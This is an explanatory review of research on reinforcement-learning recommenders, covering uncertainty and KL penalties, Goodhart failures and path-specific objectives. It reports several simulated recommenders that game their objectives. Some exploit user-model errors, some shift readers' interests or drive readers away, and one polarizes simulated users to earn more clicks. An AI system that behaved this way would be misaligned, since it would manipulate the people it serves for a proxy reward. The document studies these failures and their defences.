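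The trained policy correctly identified which of four books a real Amazon user had preferred 41.9% of the time, compared with 39.5% for a model trained to imitate the simulator's written reasoning. That test uses recorded choices by real people, but none of them saw the policy's recommendations. In a second test, the simulator stood in for the user over ten rounds. The trained policy scored highest, but it would also have scored well if it had exploited the simulator's errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test on live users and that errors may compound over the rounds.

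Unlike the Taobao model, this simulator adds each recommendation and reaction to the user's history, so what the policy shows can alter later predictions. When the team changed a user's old five-star ratings to one star, predicted interest in similar items dropped sharply. But the simulator is trained only to predict the next reaction, and it can do this without distinguishing tastes the feed created from tastes people already had. A penalty for shifting preferences requires that distinction.

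## A short-video recommender that avoids what its user model has not seen

Shi and colleagues kept Taobao's search engine close to its logged data by discouraging long vectors. A more general defense lowers the reward wherever the user model is uncertain. In *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023), Gao, Zhang and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, tried this defense on video recommendation and found a side effect. Their user model predicts clicks or viewing time and treats each person's interests as fixed, so it can't represent a change in taste, and the objective has no penalty for shifting preferences.

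### The penalty and its guarantee

The policy learns by offline RL, which means that it trains only on logs and never on live users. A neural network fitted to the logs predicts how each user would react to videos they were never shown, and the policy trains against these predictions. They are least reliable for videos that rarely appear in the logs, which leaves errors for the policy to exploit. The defense is to change the reward:

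r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ p(s, a)

Here, s is the user's recent history, a is the recommended video, r̂ is the predicted reward, p is a penalty for uncertainty, and λ is the weight on that penalty.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) introduced the formula in *MOPO*, where they worked on simulated robots. They proved that if the penalty is always at least as large as the effect of the model's error, the trained policy's true score falls short of the best policy's by at most twice the penalty the best policy would incur.

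Suppose the best policy has a true score of 10 and a total penalty of 1. The model can underestimate this policy's score by at most 1, so its predicted score is at least 9 and its penalized score is at least 8. Training picks the policy with the highest penalized score, so the chosen policy's penalized score is also at least 8. The model may overestimate the score of the chosen policy, which may be a different one, but by no more than its penalty, so the company gets a policy with a true score of at least 8.

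The guarantee is weak if the best policy does things that the logs barely cover. If its penalty were 6 instead of 1, the guaranteed minimum score would be only −2. The policy that produced the logs should incur a small penalty, though, so Yu and colleagues expect the trained policy to do at least about as well.

In one test, the logs showed a simulated four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at a 30-degree angle. Training scored 14 without the penalty and 2,531 with it. But on one dataset for a hopping robot, the penalty lowered the score from 56 to 24.

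### Why the condition is hard to check for people

The guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the model's error, and Yu and colleagues had no such penalty in practice. They trained several models and used the largest standard deviation that any of them predicted, which they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. They left λ for the user to choose. A robotics team can test its choice of λ by running the robot in the true simulator, but a video company would have to try the policy on people, including sequences of videos that nobody has yet seen.

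If the penalty is too small, it may not change which feed the recommender picks. In the earlier example of three feeds, feed C had a predicted score of 7 and a true score of 2. An uncertainty penalty of 2 would lower its predicted score to 5, still above feed A's 4.

Gao and colleagues separate the error in the immediate reward from the resulting error in the value of everything that follows, which they say is hard to estimate. Errors about preference change are mostly of the second kind. A model might correctly predict that someone will watch a football video today but fail to predict that the video will change what they want next month. The uncertainty penalty depends only on predictions of the immediate reward, so it could be close to zero in such a case.

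### Popular videos look safer

Rarely shown videos have little data, so their uncertainty estimates tend to be high and the penalty steers the policy toward popular videos. This is an example of the Matthew effect, in which items that are already popular gain more exposure. Gao and colleagues measured it as the share of recommendations from dominant categories, the most popular ones that together cover 80% of the items in the training data. On KuaiRec, a dataset of Kuaishou videos, raising λ increased both this share and the reward per video.

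The researchers examined two sets of logs to see whether repetition drives users away. KuaiRand-27K records about 322 million interactions by 27,285 video users over a month, and LFM-1b records about 1.09 billion plays by 120,322 music listeners. They calculated repeat rates for each user and day by dividing the number of views or plays by the number of different categories, artists or items. For example, someone who watches 20 videos from three categories has a category repeat rate of 6.67. They compared these rates with how often people returned the next day.

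Heavy users repeat more and also return more, so the comparison groups people by how much they watched or listened that day. Within nearly every group, people with higher repeat rates were less likely to return. This is only a correlation, and the analysis controls only for activity. People losing interest in a service might browse more narrowly before they leave, or people with narrow tastes might have less to come back for. The music logs also include tracks that listeners chose themselves, so they are weak evidence of a recommender's effects.

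### A reward for variety

The remedy is an extra term in the reward, and the resulting method is called DORL:

r̃ = r̂ − λ₁P_U + λ₂P_E

P_U is the uncertainty penalty. P_E depends on how evenly past recommenders spread their choices after the same recent history. Suppose a user has just seen videos 3, 7 and 8. The software finds every place in the logs where those three appeared together, in any order, and counts which videos came next. If the next video was always number 12, the entropy, which measures this spread, is zero. If eight videos came next equally often, it is log 8, or about 2.1.

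The term rewards the policy for choosing videos that lead to histories after which the logs contain varied recommendations. The reasoning is that if past recommenders showed only a few videos after a given history, it may be impossible to tell from the logs what users wanted at that point. The term depends on the history and not on the next video, so it can't favor a rare video directly.

As first defined, P_E is never positive, so it acts as a second penalty. The implementation rescales the entropy to lie between 0 and 1, which turns it into a bonus. A score that includes a bonus can exceed the true score, and MOPO's guarantee then no longer holds. The bonus can also be large, since λ₂ was 5 on KuaiRec while the average reward per video was below 1.

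Gao and colleagues tested the methods on recorded reactions from KuaiRec, a dataset that includes 1,411 users who watched nearly all of 3,327 videos, so they could look up a real viewing time for almost any recommendation. A session ended after 30 videos, or earlier if the recommender repeated a category too soon. The table gives averages over all of training.

| Method on KuaiRec | Reward per video | Videos per session | Total reward | Share from dominant categories |
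|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.770 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 36% |
| Uncertainty penalty | 0.892 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 48% |
| DORL | 0.767 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 38% |

The uncertainty penalty raised the reward per video by 16%, but sessions ended sooner, so the total reward fell slightly. DORL's total was 70% higher than the total with no penalty, entirely because its sessions were longer. The gain was much smaller on a second dataset, KuaiRand, where DORL scored 11.9 and the other two methods both scored 10.9.

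These results depend heavily on the rule for ending sessions, which the team assumed rather than learned from data. Because the rule ends sessions over repeated categories, it favors a method like DORL that promotes variety. When the team made the simulated users more tolerant of repetition, other methods that use a user model could beat DORL.

### Narrower tastes without unfamiliar behavior

The test users' reactions were also fixed. Someone's response to a football video was the same whether it was their first or their twentieth, so the experiment couldn't show whether any of the policies changed what people wanted.

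An uncertainty penalty would do little to stop the recommender from narrowing people's interests. If past feeds often showed long runs of football videos to people who liked football, the logs contain plenty of data on how those people behave. The model can then predict their clicks confidently, so the penalty stays small even if each run makes them less interested in everything else. Their narrower viewing would also enter the logs later used to retrain the model.

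Adding an uncertainty penalty to a preference-shift penalty could help if it kept the policy in situations where the user model predicts preference shifts accurately. However, a model that predicts clicks accurately may not predict those shifts accurately.

### Confident errors

The uncertainty estimate also has errors, because it comes from the same models as the predicted reward. These models all learn from the same logs and treat interests as fixed, so they can all give the same wrong answer, like the straight lines in Bastani and colleagues' example. The search makes this worse, because a policy gains most where the predicted reward is too high and the estimated uncertainty is too low.

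Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *ROLeR* that an inaccurate user model also distorts the uncertainty estimate. They found that DORL's reward predictions on KuaiRec had large errors at every level of reward. ROLeR replaces the predictions with the average feedback of similar users, and measures uncertainty by how much those users differ from the target user. As the formula is written, this measure depends only on the user, so an unusual sequence of videos gets no extra penalty.

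Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue in *DARLR* against keeping the reward estimates fixed during training, because the policy then learns to prioritize overrated items that later disappoint users. DARLR keeps revising the estimates by choosing new groups of similar users. Its penalty is large when an estimate has just changed a lot and the chosen users seem unrepresentative. An estimate that has stopped changing gets no penalty, even if it is wrong.

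The table compares these methods with a policy trained directly on the rewards used in the test.

| Method | KuaiRec total reward | KuaiRec share from dominant categories | KuaiRand total reward | KuaiRand share from dominant categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORL | 20.5 | 38% | 11.9 | 30% |
| ROLeR | 33.2 | 44% | 13.5 | 40% |
| DARLR | 35.2 | 49% | 13.8 | 42% |
| Trained on the test rewards | 36.7 | 56% | 14.4 | 41% |

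Better reward estimates closed most of the gap to the last row, though some of ROLeR's gain on KuaiRec came from other changes to the software. DORL itself scored 24.4 with those changes.

On KuaiRec, the policy with access to the true rewards relied on dominant categories the most. Some of the concentration therefore reflects what people like to watch, and the ROLeR paper suggests keeping the share of dominant categories within a range instead of minimizing it. The result also means that correcting the model's errors doesn't remove the pressure toward popular content, and a recommender that predicts current tastes perfectly could still narrow them.

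The uncertainty estimate seems to matter more on some datasets than on others. Shu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Balancing Revisited*, estimate uncertainty by sampling many predictions from one generative model, and add a second term for variety. Their method scored 14.1 on KuaiRand. Removing the variety terms lowered the score to 11.3, while replacing the generative model with DORL's type of network lowered it to 12.1. On a small shopping dataset, replacing the model lowered the score more than removing the variety terms did.

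### Staying close to an earlier policy

Another defense penalizes the policy for behaving differently from an earlier one, without using the model's uncertainty. The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Developers use the same penalty when they train a chatbot to score well on a reward model fitted to people's judgments.

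Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this defense can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. If the true reward isn't heavy-tailed too, some policies then have an arbitrarily high predicted reward and a KL divergence from the starting policy close to zero, yet are no better in reality than the starting policy.

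Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally does something whose reward the model greatly overestimates. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Under the old policy, an error above 1,000 happens once in a billion times. Raising its frequency to 1% adds at least 10 to the average predicted reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Making errors above a million happen once in 100,000 times gives the same gain at a divergence of only about 0.0003. With exponential tails, where the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, either change would require a divergence of about 10.

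The penalty can work if the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models for chatbots and found their rewards mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. Producing the best example 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. But they couldn't search every possible text, and they think that in practice the errors probably depend on the true reward.

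The proof shows that bad policies with a low divergence exist, but not that training will find them. This kind of failure also can't happen when the reward has an upper limit, so the proof doesn't apply directly to a recommender whose reward is at most 1 per click. It could matter more for a recommender rewarded by revenue, where a few predicted rewards might be enormous.

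## Simulated news recommenders that change their own audience

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) simulates news readers whose tastes can change and who can stop coming back. The simulated viewers in Gao and colleagues' experiments had fixed tastes, but they ended a session early if the recommender repeated itself. The news recommender learns to predict clicks, and its objective does not penalize changing readers' preferences. It can become more accurate by learning to predict its current readers better, by changing readers' interests so that they are easier to predict, or by changing which readers return.

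Changing interests and changing the audience are both forms of *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm causes. When a crash predictor trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, its inputs shift, but it did not cause the shift. Krueger and colleagues stress that causing a shift can be good. For example, a collision alarm is meant to prevent the crashes it predicts, and doing so changes the alarm's data. But a news recommender that makes its readers more predictable improves its score in a way its designers did not intend.

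### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for some behavior *present* if the behavior would improve measured performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learning algorithm if, with enough capacity and training, the algorithm would learn the behavior more often than by chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

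A news recommender has an incentive to drive readers away whenever some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others. If training scores only the current click, tomorrow's audience has no effect on what the recommender learns, and the incentive stays hidden. A different training method with the same objective could reveal it. Even then, the recommender might not act on the incentive, for example because it can't learn which articles drive people away.

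Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to change people's preferences over rewarding a system for preserving them, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet good arguments or evidence.

The training method in the study is population-based training, in which several learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the software replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. It can also make random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner trains only on its immediate results, but its score at selection depends partly on its earlier actions, so learners that have made their own task easier tend to survive.

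### Two small tests

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the variation in the other on the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the error of 1 on the second, for a total of about 1.25.

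The benefit comes one step later, so ordinary training doesn't account for it and the predictions stay near zero. With population-based training, the predictions of learners in large populations often rose above 0.5.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. An agent averages 0 points per round if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents to maximize only the current round's reward, so the intended behavior is to defect.

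Agents trained alone almost always defected, but those trained in large populations often cooperated, even when the software selected agents after every round. A steady cooperator scores higher than a steady defector in any single round because it benefits from having cooperated in the previous one. Agents trained without a population using Q-learning, an RL method that estimates the value of each action, also cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Those runs had a specially chosen starting point, and without it the agents always learned to defect.

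Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. If a learner gives up points to improve its environment, the next learner there gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage in selection. In both tests, context swapping brought the unwanted behavior close to the level seen without population-based training. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

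### The simulated news site

The news site has ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each reader type has a loyalty score, which determines how often its readers visit, and an interest score for each type of article. At each step a reader arrives, and the recommender sees the reader's type and chooses an article type for the top position. The reader then clicks on an article, most often one of a type that interests them. Two updates follow for that type of reader:

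- loyalty rises by 0.03 × the reader's interest in the top article, or falls if that interest is negative
- interest in the top article's type rises by 0.003, after which the software rescales all of the reader type's interests to a fixed overall length

The loyalty update represents self-selection, in which people return to outlets that suit them. The interest update represents the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable when they have seen it before.

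Each type's share of visits is proportional to e raised to the power of its loyalty. If one type gains a point of loyalty on another, the ratio of its visits to the other's rises by a factor of about 2.7. With an interest of 0.5 in the top article, a type needs about 67 visits to gain that point. Types that visit more often also get more updates, so a small early lead can grow.

The recommender is a small neural network that learns from past clicks to predict the next one. In each of 20 trials, Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders, each on its own copy of the site, and replaced the four least accurate with copies of the four most accurate every ten steps. They repeated the trials without copying, using the same random seeds.

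Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests shift faster and further, and sped up changes in the audience. The audience usually narrowed to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps.

Part of the extra shift might reflect better predictions, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Compared with recommenders trained without copying, those from population-based training caused more change in both interests and audience above 60% accuracy, but less change below it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners could exploit the revealed incentive. The comparison is an imperfect control because narrowing the audience can itself raise accuracy.

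The 60% threshold is also hard to interpret. Under the click formula in the paper's appendix, no reader would choose their favorite type of article more than about 24% of the time, so clicks in the software probably depended more strongly on interests than they do in the formula. The pattern also requires a roughly even mix of readers at the start and a loyalty rate higher than the interest rate.

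Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce either shift on the news site when combined with population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues believe the method doesn't suit this setting because the 20 copies of the site soon differ, and the best recommendation on one may be wrong on another. In the small tests, every copy had the same best answer.

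Krueger and colleagues emphasize that some shift is certain in this environment because they wrote both updates by hand. The experiment shows that changing the training method can increase the shift even when the objective stays the same. It doesn't show how strong either effect is in real readers.

### What a penalty on interest change would miss

On this news site, a preference-shift penalty could count every change in users' interests and still let the recommender change its audience by influencing who leaves, because the penalty doesn't count departures.

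Suppose a site has 100 readers and measures each one's interest in political scandal from 0 to 10. Half score 2 and half score 8, so the average is 5. The site starts running more scandal stories, and 40 of the low scorers leave. The average among the remaining 60 readers is now 7, although nobody's interest has changed.

A penalty on each remaining reader's change would be zero. A penalty on the change in the average would be based on a shift of 2, even though that shift comes from readers leaving, not from a change in taste. If engagement equals the interest score, a user model with no variable for leaving would predict total engagement of 500, but the site would get 420. The model would therefore overestimate the policy's engagement by 80 before any penalty.

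Departures can also hide real changes in taste. Suppose instead that the new feed raises every reader's interest by 1, and that half of the high scorers leave. The site keeps 50 readers who score 3 and 25 who score 9, so the average is still 5. A penalty on changes in the average would be zero even though every remaining reader has changed. A policy trained with that penalty could avoid it by finding this combination, even if the model predicted each reader's interests perfectly.

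A better measure would follow every reader who was there at the start, including those who later left. But a site's logs on a reader stop when that reader leaves, so the site would have to estimate the reader's later preferences. Some readers would have left under any feed, so the site would also need a baseline for departures as well as for preferences. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), a survey of mathematical models, describes some models that could help. These include whether a viewer has left, and either treat the chance of leaving as constant or make it depend on the quality of recent recommendations.

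Departures can heavily skew an audience even when everyone's tastes are fixed. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) analyzes a service with four types of user. In one version, the types join in equal numbers, and their chances of leaving in each period are 1/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 9/16. Once arrivals and departures balance, the most loyal type makes up 56% of users and the least loyal about 6%. The users in this service's logs would therefore differ greatly from the people who try it.

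A live trial might not reveal the harm in time. Ma considers a new algorithm that raises recommendation quality by 75% for the users served worst and lowers it by about 6% for those served best. In the simulation, the number of users rises at first and stays above its old level until the seventh period. The number then falls permanently below that level, because the well-served group is larger and loses people slowly. If a period were a month, a six-month test would favor the wrong algorithm. The model is deliberately simple, and Ma doesn't fit it to data from a real service.

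### A recommender that polarizes users before satisfying them

Krueger and colleagues trained their recommender only to predict the current click. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023), the policy learns by RL to maximize clicks over a whole session, so any clicks gained by changing a user's preferences count directly toward its score. This setup also has no penalty on preference change, and the policy learns directly from simulated users rather than from a learned model of them.

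Kasirzadeh and Evans define *user tampering* with a causal diagram that includes the user's hidden interests. Tampering is learnable if a system can affect those interests and doing so would raise its expected reward. A policy exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have learned from the same training if recommendations didn't affect later preferences. Their simulation omits friends, news events and everything else that changes people's politics. Later work tries to remove the incentive to tamper by cutting the causal paths through which a policy benefits from changing people.

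In the simulation, a policy makes 30 recommendations from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and it earns one point per click. Its only inputs are how often it has recommended each source and how often the user clicked. There are five kinds of user, such as the "strong left" user, who clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Left-wing users who are shown a right-wing article become more likely to click on left-wing articles later, and the reverse holds for right-wing users. This rule simplifies findings that exposure to opposing views can polarize people.

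Suppose each opposing article raises the chance that the user clicks on an article from their own side by a fifth, up to the simulation's limit of 75%. A policy that shows the strong-left user 30 left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. A policy that starts with four right-wing articles gets 0.4 clicks from them, but they raise the click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%. The remaining 26 articles, all left-wing, bring 19.5 clicks, for a total of about 20.

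The Q-learning policy works in much the same way. With left-wing users, it first shows left-wing and centrist articles to identify the user's politics. It then shows mostly right-wing articles, despite their low click rate, followed by left-wing ones for roughly the second half of the session. It does the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom its choices can't polarize, it mostly follows their existing tastes. The same three phases appeared with four kinds of user that were absent from training.

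Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this policy with a crude baseline that recommends at random for ten steps and then recommends only the source with the best click rate. The baseline earned similar rewards, which they take as evidence that a policy can do about as well without exploiting tampering. Even so, repeated training kept producing the polarizing policy.

Ten random choices include about three opposing articles. If each one raises the strong-left user's click rate by a fifth, as assumed, three would raise it from 40% to 69%. The random baseline may therefore have earned part of its reward by accidentally polarizing users. A fairer comparison would score it on users whose preferences can't change.

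The designers built the influence in by hand, as on the simulated news site. An agent that can find a high-reward rule in a simulation with three actions might not find a weaker, noisier effect in real people. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that the environment is highly simplified and suggest testing more realistic effects, longer sessions and deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network.

Sparr (2022) used deep Q-learning in the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*. Users place themselves on a scale from far left to far right. Articles can pull them closer or push them away, and users who keep seeing articles they don't click on may quit. Sparr trained three policies and compared them with random recommendations and a simple baseline on the same 1,000 simulated users.

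| Policy | Share of recommendations clicked | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Simple baseline | 61% | 20% |
| RL, rewarded for all clicks | 60% | 15% |
| RL, rewarded only for clicks on extreme articles | 59% | 18% |
| RL, rewarded only for clicks on moderate articles | 51% | 23% |

The policy rewarded for all clicks caused only small average changes in belief. This weakens the case that RL will generally learn to polarize people, since polarizing users in this environment would have earned the policy little extra reward. But the policy rarely showed far-left or far-right articles and lost more of the users at both extremes, even though it was penalized one point for each user who left. By the end, no far-right users remained. Some had probably quit and others had probably moved toward the center, but the final mix of beliefs doesn't show how much each contributed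 to their disappearance.

The policy that was rewarded only for clicks on extreme articles strongly polarized most users, and close to half of the centrists left the platform. An audit that measured only the remaining users would have missed the centrists who left.

### Evidence about real audiences

A system can drive people away without any incentive to do so. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied services that repeatedly retrain a model to minimize average error. People the model serves badly are more likely to leave, so the service has less data about people like them, and the next model serves them worse. In one simulation, the model started out about equally accurate for two groups of the same size. Random fluctuations gave one group a slight advantage, and after 500 rounds the other had almost disappeared.

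Hashimoto and colleagues also asked 1,000 crowd workers to retype tweets with an autocomplete system and say whether they would keep using it. The tweets came from two sets, one mostly in African-American English and the other in standard American English. The researchers then used the answers to simulate many rounds of use. Training that gave extra weight to the largest errors raised retention for the minority dialect from 70% to 85% and lowered it only slightly for the other. The answers came from real people, but saying you would stop using a service is weaker evidence than actually stopping.

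*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, a disadvantaged group can disappear from such a system. The group can shrink faster if the system also changes the characteristics of the people who stay. Common fairness rules may not prevent this, because they may equalize something other than what makes people stay.

Field experiments on recommenders offer more indirect evidence. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), personalized podcast recommendations on Spotify increased the number of podcasts streamed per user by about 29%, compared with recommendations based on popularity. They also made each user's listening less varied, which, according to the paper, can affect how many users leave.

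Twitter, now called X, is the clearest real example of a changing audience. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) used national election surveys and found that posting there had swung by nearly 50 percentage points from Democrats to Republicans. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) followed 6,786 people who posted political news links there in both 2020 and 2024, and estimated each person's politics from those links. Of those who leaned left in 2020, 96.2% still did in 2024, and 87.4% of those who leaned right still leaned right.

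In 2024, the combined audience of Twitter and Bluesky, a newer rival, looked much like Twitter's audience in 2020. This resembles the example of 100 readers, in which the average moved mainly because people left. But Di Martino and colleagues could follow only people who stayed and kept posting, so those people's stability doesn't show whether the people who left had changed first.

Neither study shows that a recommender caused the change. Twitter's owner and moderation rules also changed during those years, and Di Martino and colleagues say their data don't support strong causal claims. To isolate the recommender's effect, a platform would have to randomly assign people to different feeds and keep measuring the preferences of those who left.

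## Path-specific objectives and influences missing from the causal diagram

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned to polarize its users because polarized users clicked more. A penalty on preference shifts would be meant to offset the reward from those extra clicks. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead proposes an objective with no such penalty, in which effects that pass through people's preferences add nothing to the reward. Its experiments use the true rules of a simulation rather than a learned model of preference dynamics. A company that applied the method to real people would need such a model, and would need to know every route by which its system can change what people want.

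### Causal diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows a decision, a goal and the things that connect them, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects scores directly, and also through attendance:

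- lecture online → test score
- lecture online → attendance → test score

A decision-maker has a *control incentive* over something if changing it is a useful means to the goal. Carey and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible in a diagram exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the goal. Illness also affects attendance, but no arrow runs from the decision to illness, so the lecturer can have a control incentive over attendance but not over illness.

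In a news feed, the policy chooses which articles to show, and its goal is clicks. The articles affect clicks directly, and they also affect the reader's interests, which in turn affect later clicks. The second causal path gives the policy an incentive to change those interests.

### Delicate and robust state

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are a likely example, because it may be unethical to build a ranking of them into a reward, and a determined persuader can distort them. The rest is *robust* state, such as the bandwidth that a video feed uses, which a designer can penalize directly in the reward.

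Removing the incentive to change delicate state is safe only if that state is *stable*, meaning that the side effects of actions with other aims are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare stable state to a puzzle box that opens under pressure at the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest, without proving it, that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions. They describe stability as a matter of degree, to be determined empirically.

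### Holding preferences to a default course

For each action the system might take, the path-specific objective is the expected return if the system takes that action while the delicate state develops as it would have under a default action. In symbols:

score(a) = U(a, Z_ā)

Here, a is the action, ā is the default action, Z_ā is the course that preferences would take under the default, and U is the return, assuming a fixed policy for later steps. Preferences still affect clicks in this calculation, but the action can't affect preferences.

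A comment on a critique by Armstrong and Gorman (2021), *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, gives an example. A site suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves as soon as they ignore a suggestion. They click on any cat post with a probability of 50%. They click on a first panda post with a probability of only 40%, but reading it wins them over, and they then click on every panda post that follows. The expected numbers of clicks are:

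| Plan | Actual clicks | Clicks with interests held |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A policy trained on actual clicks shows pandas, while one trained on the path-specific objective shows cats and gets about one fewer click per visit.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default course of preferences: simulate them under a trusted policy, such as a random feed; apply a rule for how they usually drift; or hold them at a fixed value. Carroll and colleagues' penalty used similar baselines, but it lowered the score for any predicted move away from them that raised engagement. The path-specific objective does not penalize a policy for changing preferences as a side effect.

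In a second example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary policy pushes the person into a river and earns 10. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the robot takes the long path unless the person has already fallen in, in which case it takes the short one. When Farquhar and colleagues made the robot act at random a tenth of the time, its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43, because it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the clear path.

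They consider this adaptability desirable in many cases. In a news feed, a policy that had accidentally radicalized a reader would then serve the reader's new taste. If the designers hold interests at their current value at each decision, the altered taste becomes the new starting point.

### The news-recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where readers grow more interested in whatever they see. Population-based training, which replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best, had increased this shift in interests. Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy, calculating it as if readers' interests had followed a default course.

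The team used 100 random seeds, and each run lasted 2,000 steps. All three kinds of default kept readers' interests closer to where they started than ordinary population-based training did, and the random-feed default worked slightly better than the other two. Accuracy hardly fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, slowed the shift in interests at first but increased it later, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

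Readers' interests still changed under the new objective. Even a recommender that picked articles at random changed them somewhat, and an accurate one changes them faster because it shows each person the same topics more often. The news site is therefore unstable in the paper's sense, and removing the incentive did not make it safe.

The team classified interests as delicate but loyalty and audience as robust, because they thought a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. As intended, loyalty shifted about as much under the new objective as without it. A recommender can therefore still gain by bringing back predictable readers and losing the others. In the earlier example of 100 readers, a policy scored on engagement per reader would gain when the 40 less interested readers left, even if interests were held fixed.

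Extra visits also change readers' interests further. The policy gets credit for those visits, but not for the change they cause.

### When an arrow is missing

The method removes only the influence that the designers put in the diagram. Suppose reading a panda post doesn't change the user's interests but leads them to join a group of panda fans, whose members then persuade them to click on every later panda post. The designers' diagram includes interests but no groups. A click model fitted to the site's logs would learn that people who read one panda post click on the rest, and it would represent this as a direct effect of the posts. Holding interests fixed would not remove that effect. The panda plan would score 2.00 again and beat the cat plan, so the policy would earn reward for influence that the objective was supposed to exclude.

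Beliefs can have the same effect. A reader who comes to believe that pandas are dying out may click on every panda story without liking pandas any more than before.

An arrow missing from the causal diagram can also corrupt the default course. Farquhar and colleagues stress that the held value must not depend on the action, even indirectly. Suppose the designers forecast a reader's interests from what the reader's friends post, and treat those posts as outside events. If the feed also influences the friends, showing them pandas leads them to post about pandas, which raises the forecast of the reader's "default" interest in pandas. The policy can then raise its score by influencing the friends, and the calculation treats the result as natural drift.

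Armstrong and Gorman describe a similar failure in a mobile game that chooses each new player's opponent. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive sword may conclude that the sword is worth buying, though a cheap longsword is exactly as good. The designers respond by predicting purchases from the player's original ranking of the items. This works if the flashy sword changes only the ranking. But the match also affects the player's knowledge of the game. For instance, a player who remembers that the flashy sword won might buy it for that reason. If that knowledge is correlated with the ranking, the policy can behave as if it were manipulating the ranking.

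The researchers who developed the causal-diagram method replied that a policy without a control incentive can indeed influence people as a side effect. They renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than that, because the policy can learn to act just as a manipulator would. Another commenter pointed out that the designers could also hold gameplay knowledge fixed. Each addition of this kind makes the policy less able to manipulate players, but also less able to do its job. The commenter noted that choosing opponents at random would achieve the same thing more simply.

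The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues defines incentives for influence more broadly, so that they include accidental side effects. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge these side effects but leave them to future work. For example, the article that most interests a reader may also radicalize them, and a policy optimized only for today's click would show it. Farquhar and colleagues add that it is hard to draw the right diagram for a real setting or to observe people's beliefs, and that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

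### Why experiments can't supply the score

Even with a complete diagram, the objective usually requires a quantity that no experiment can measure. This happens when an action changes a variable that affects the reward both through preferences and by another route. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls such a variable a *recanting witness*. It cites a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, in diagrams without hidden variables, data can determine the effect along the chosen routes if and only if there is no recanting witness. Feeds contain many recanting witnesses, since a click today can affect both the reader's interests and what the reader does tomorrow.

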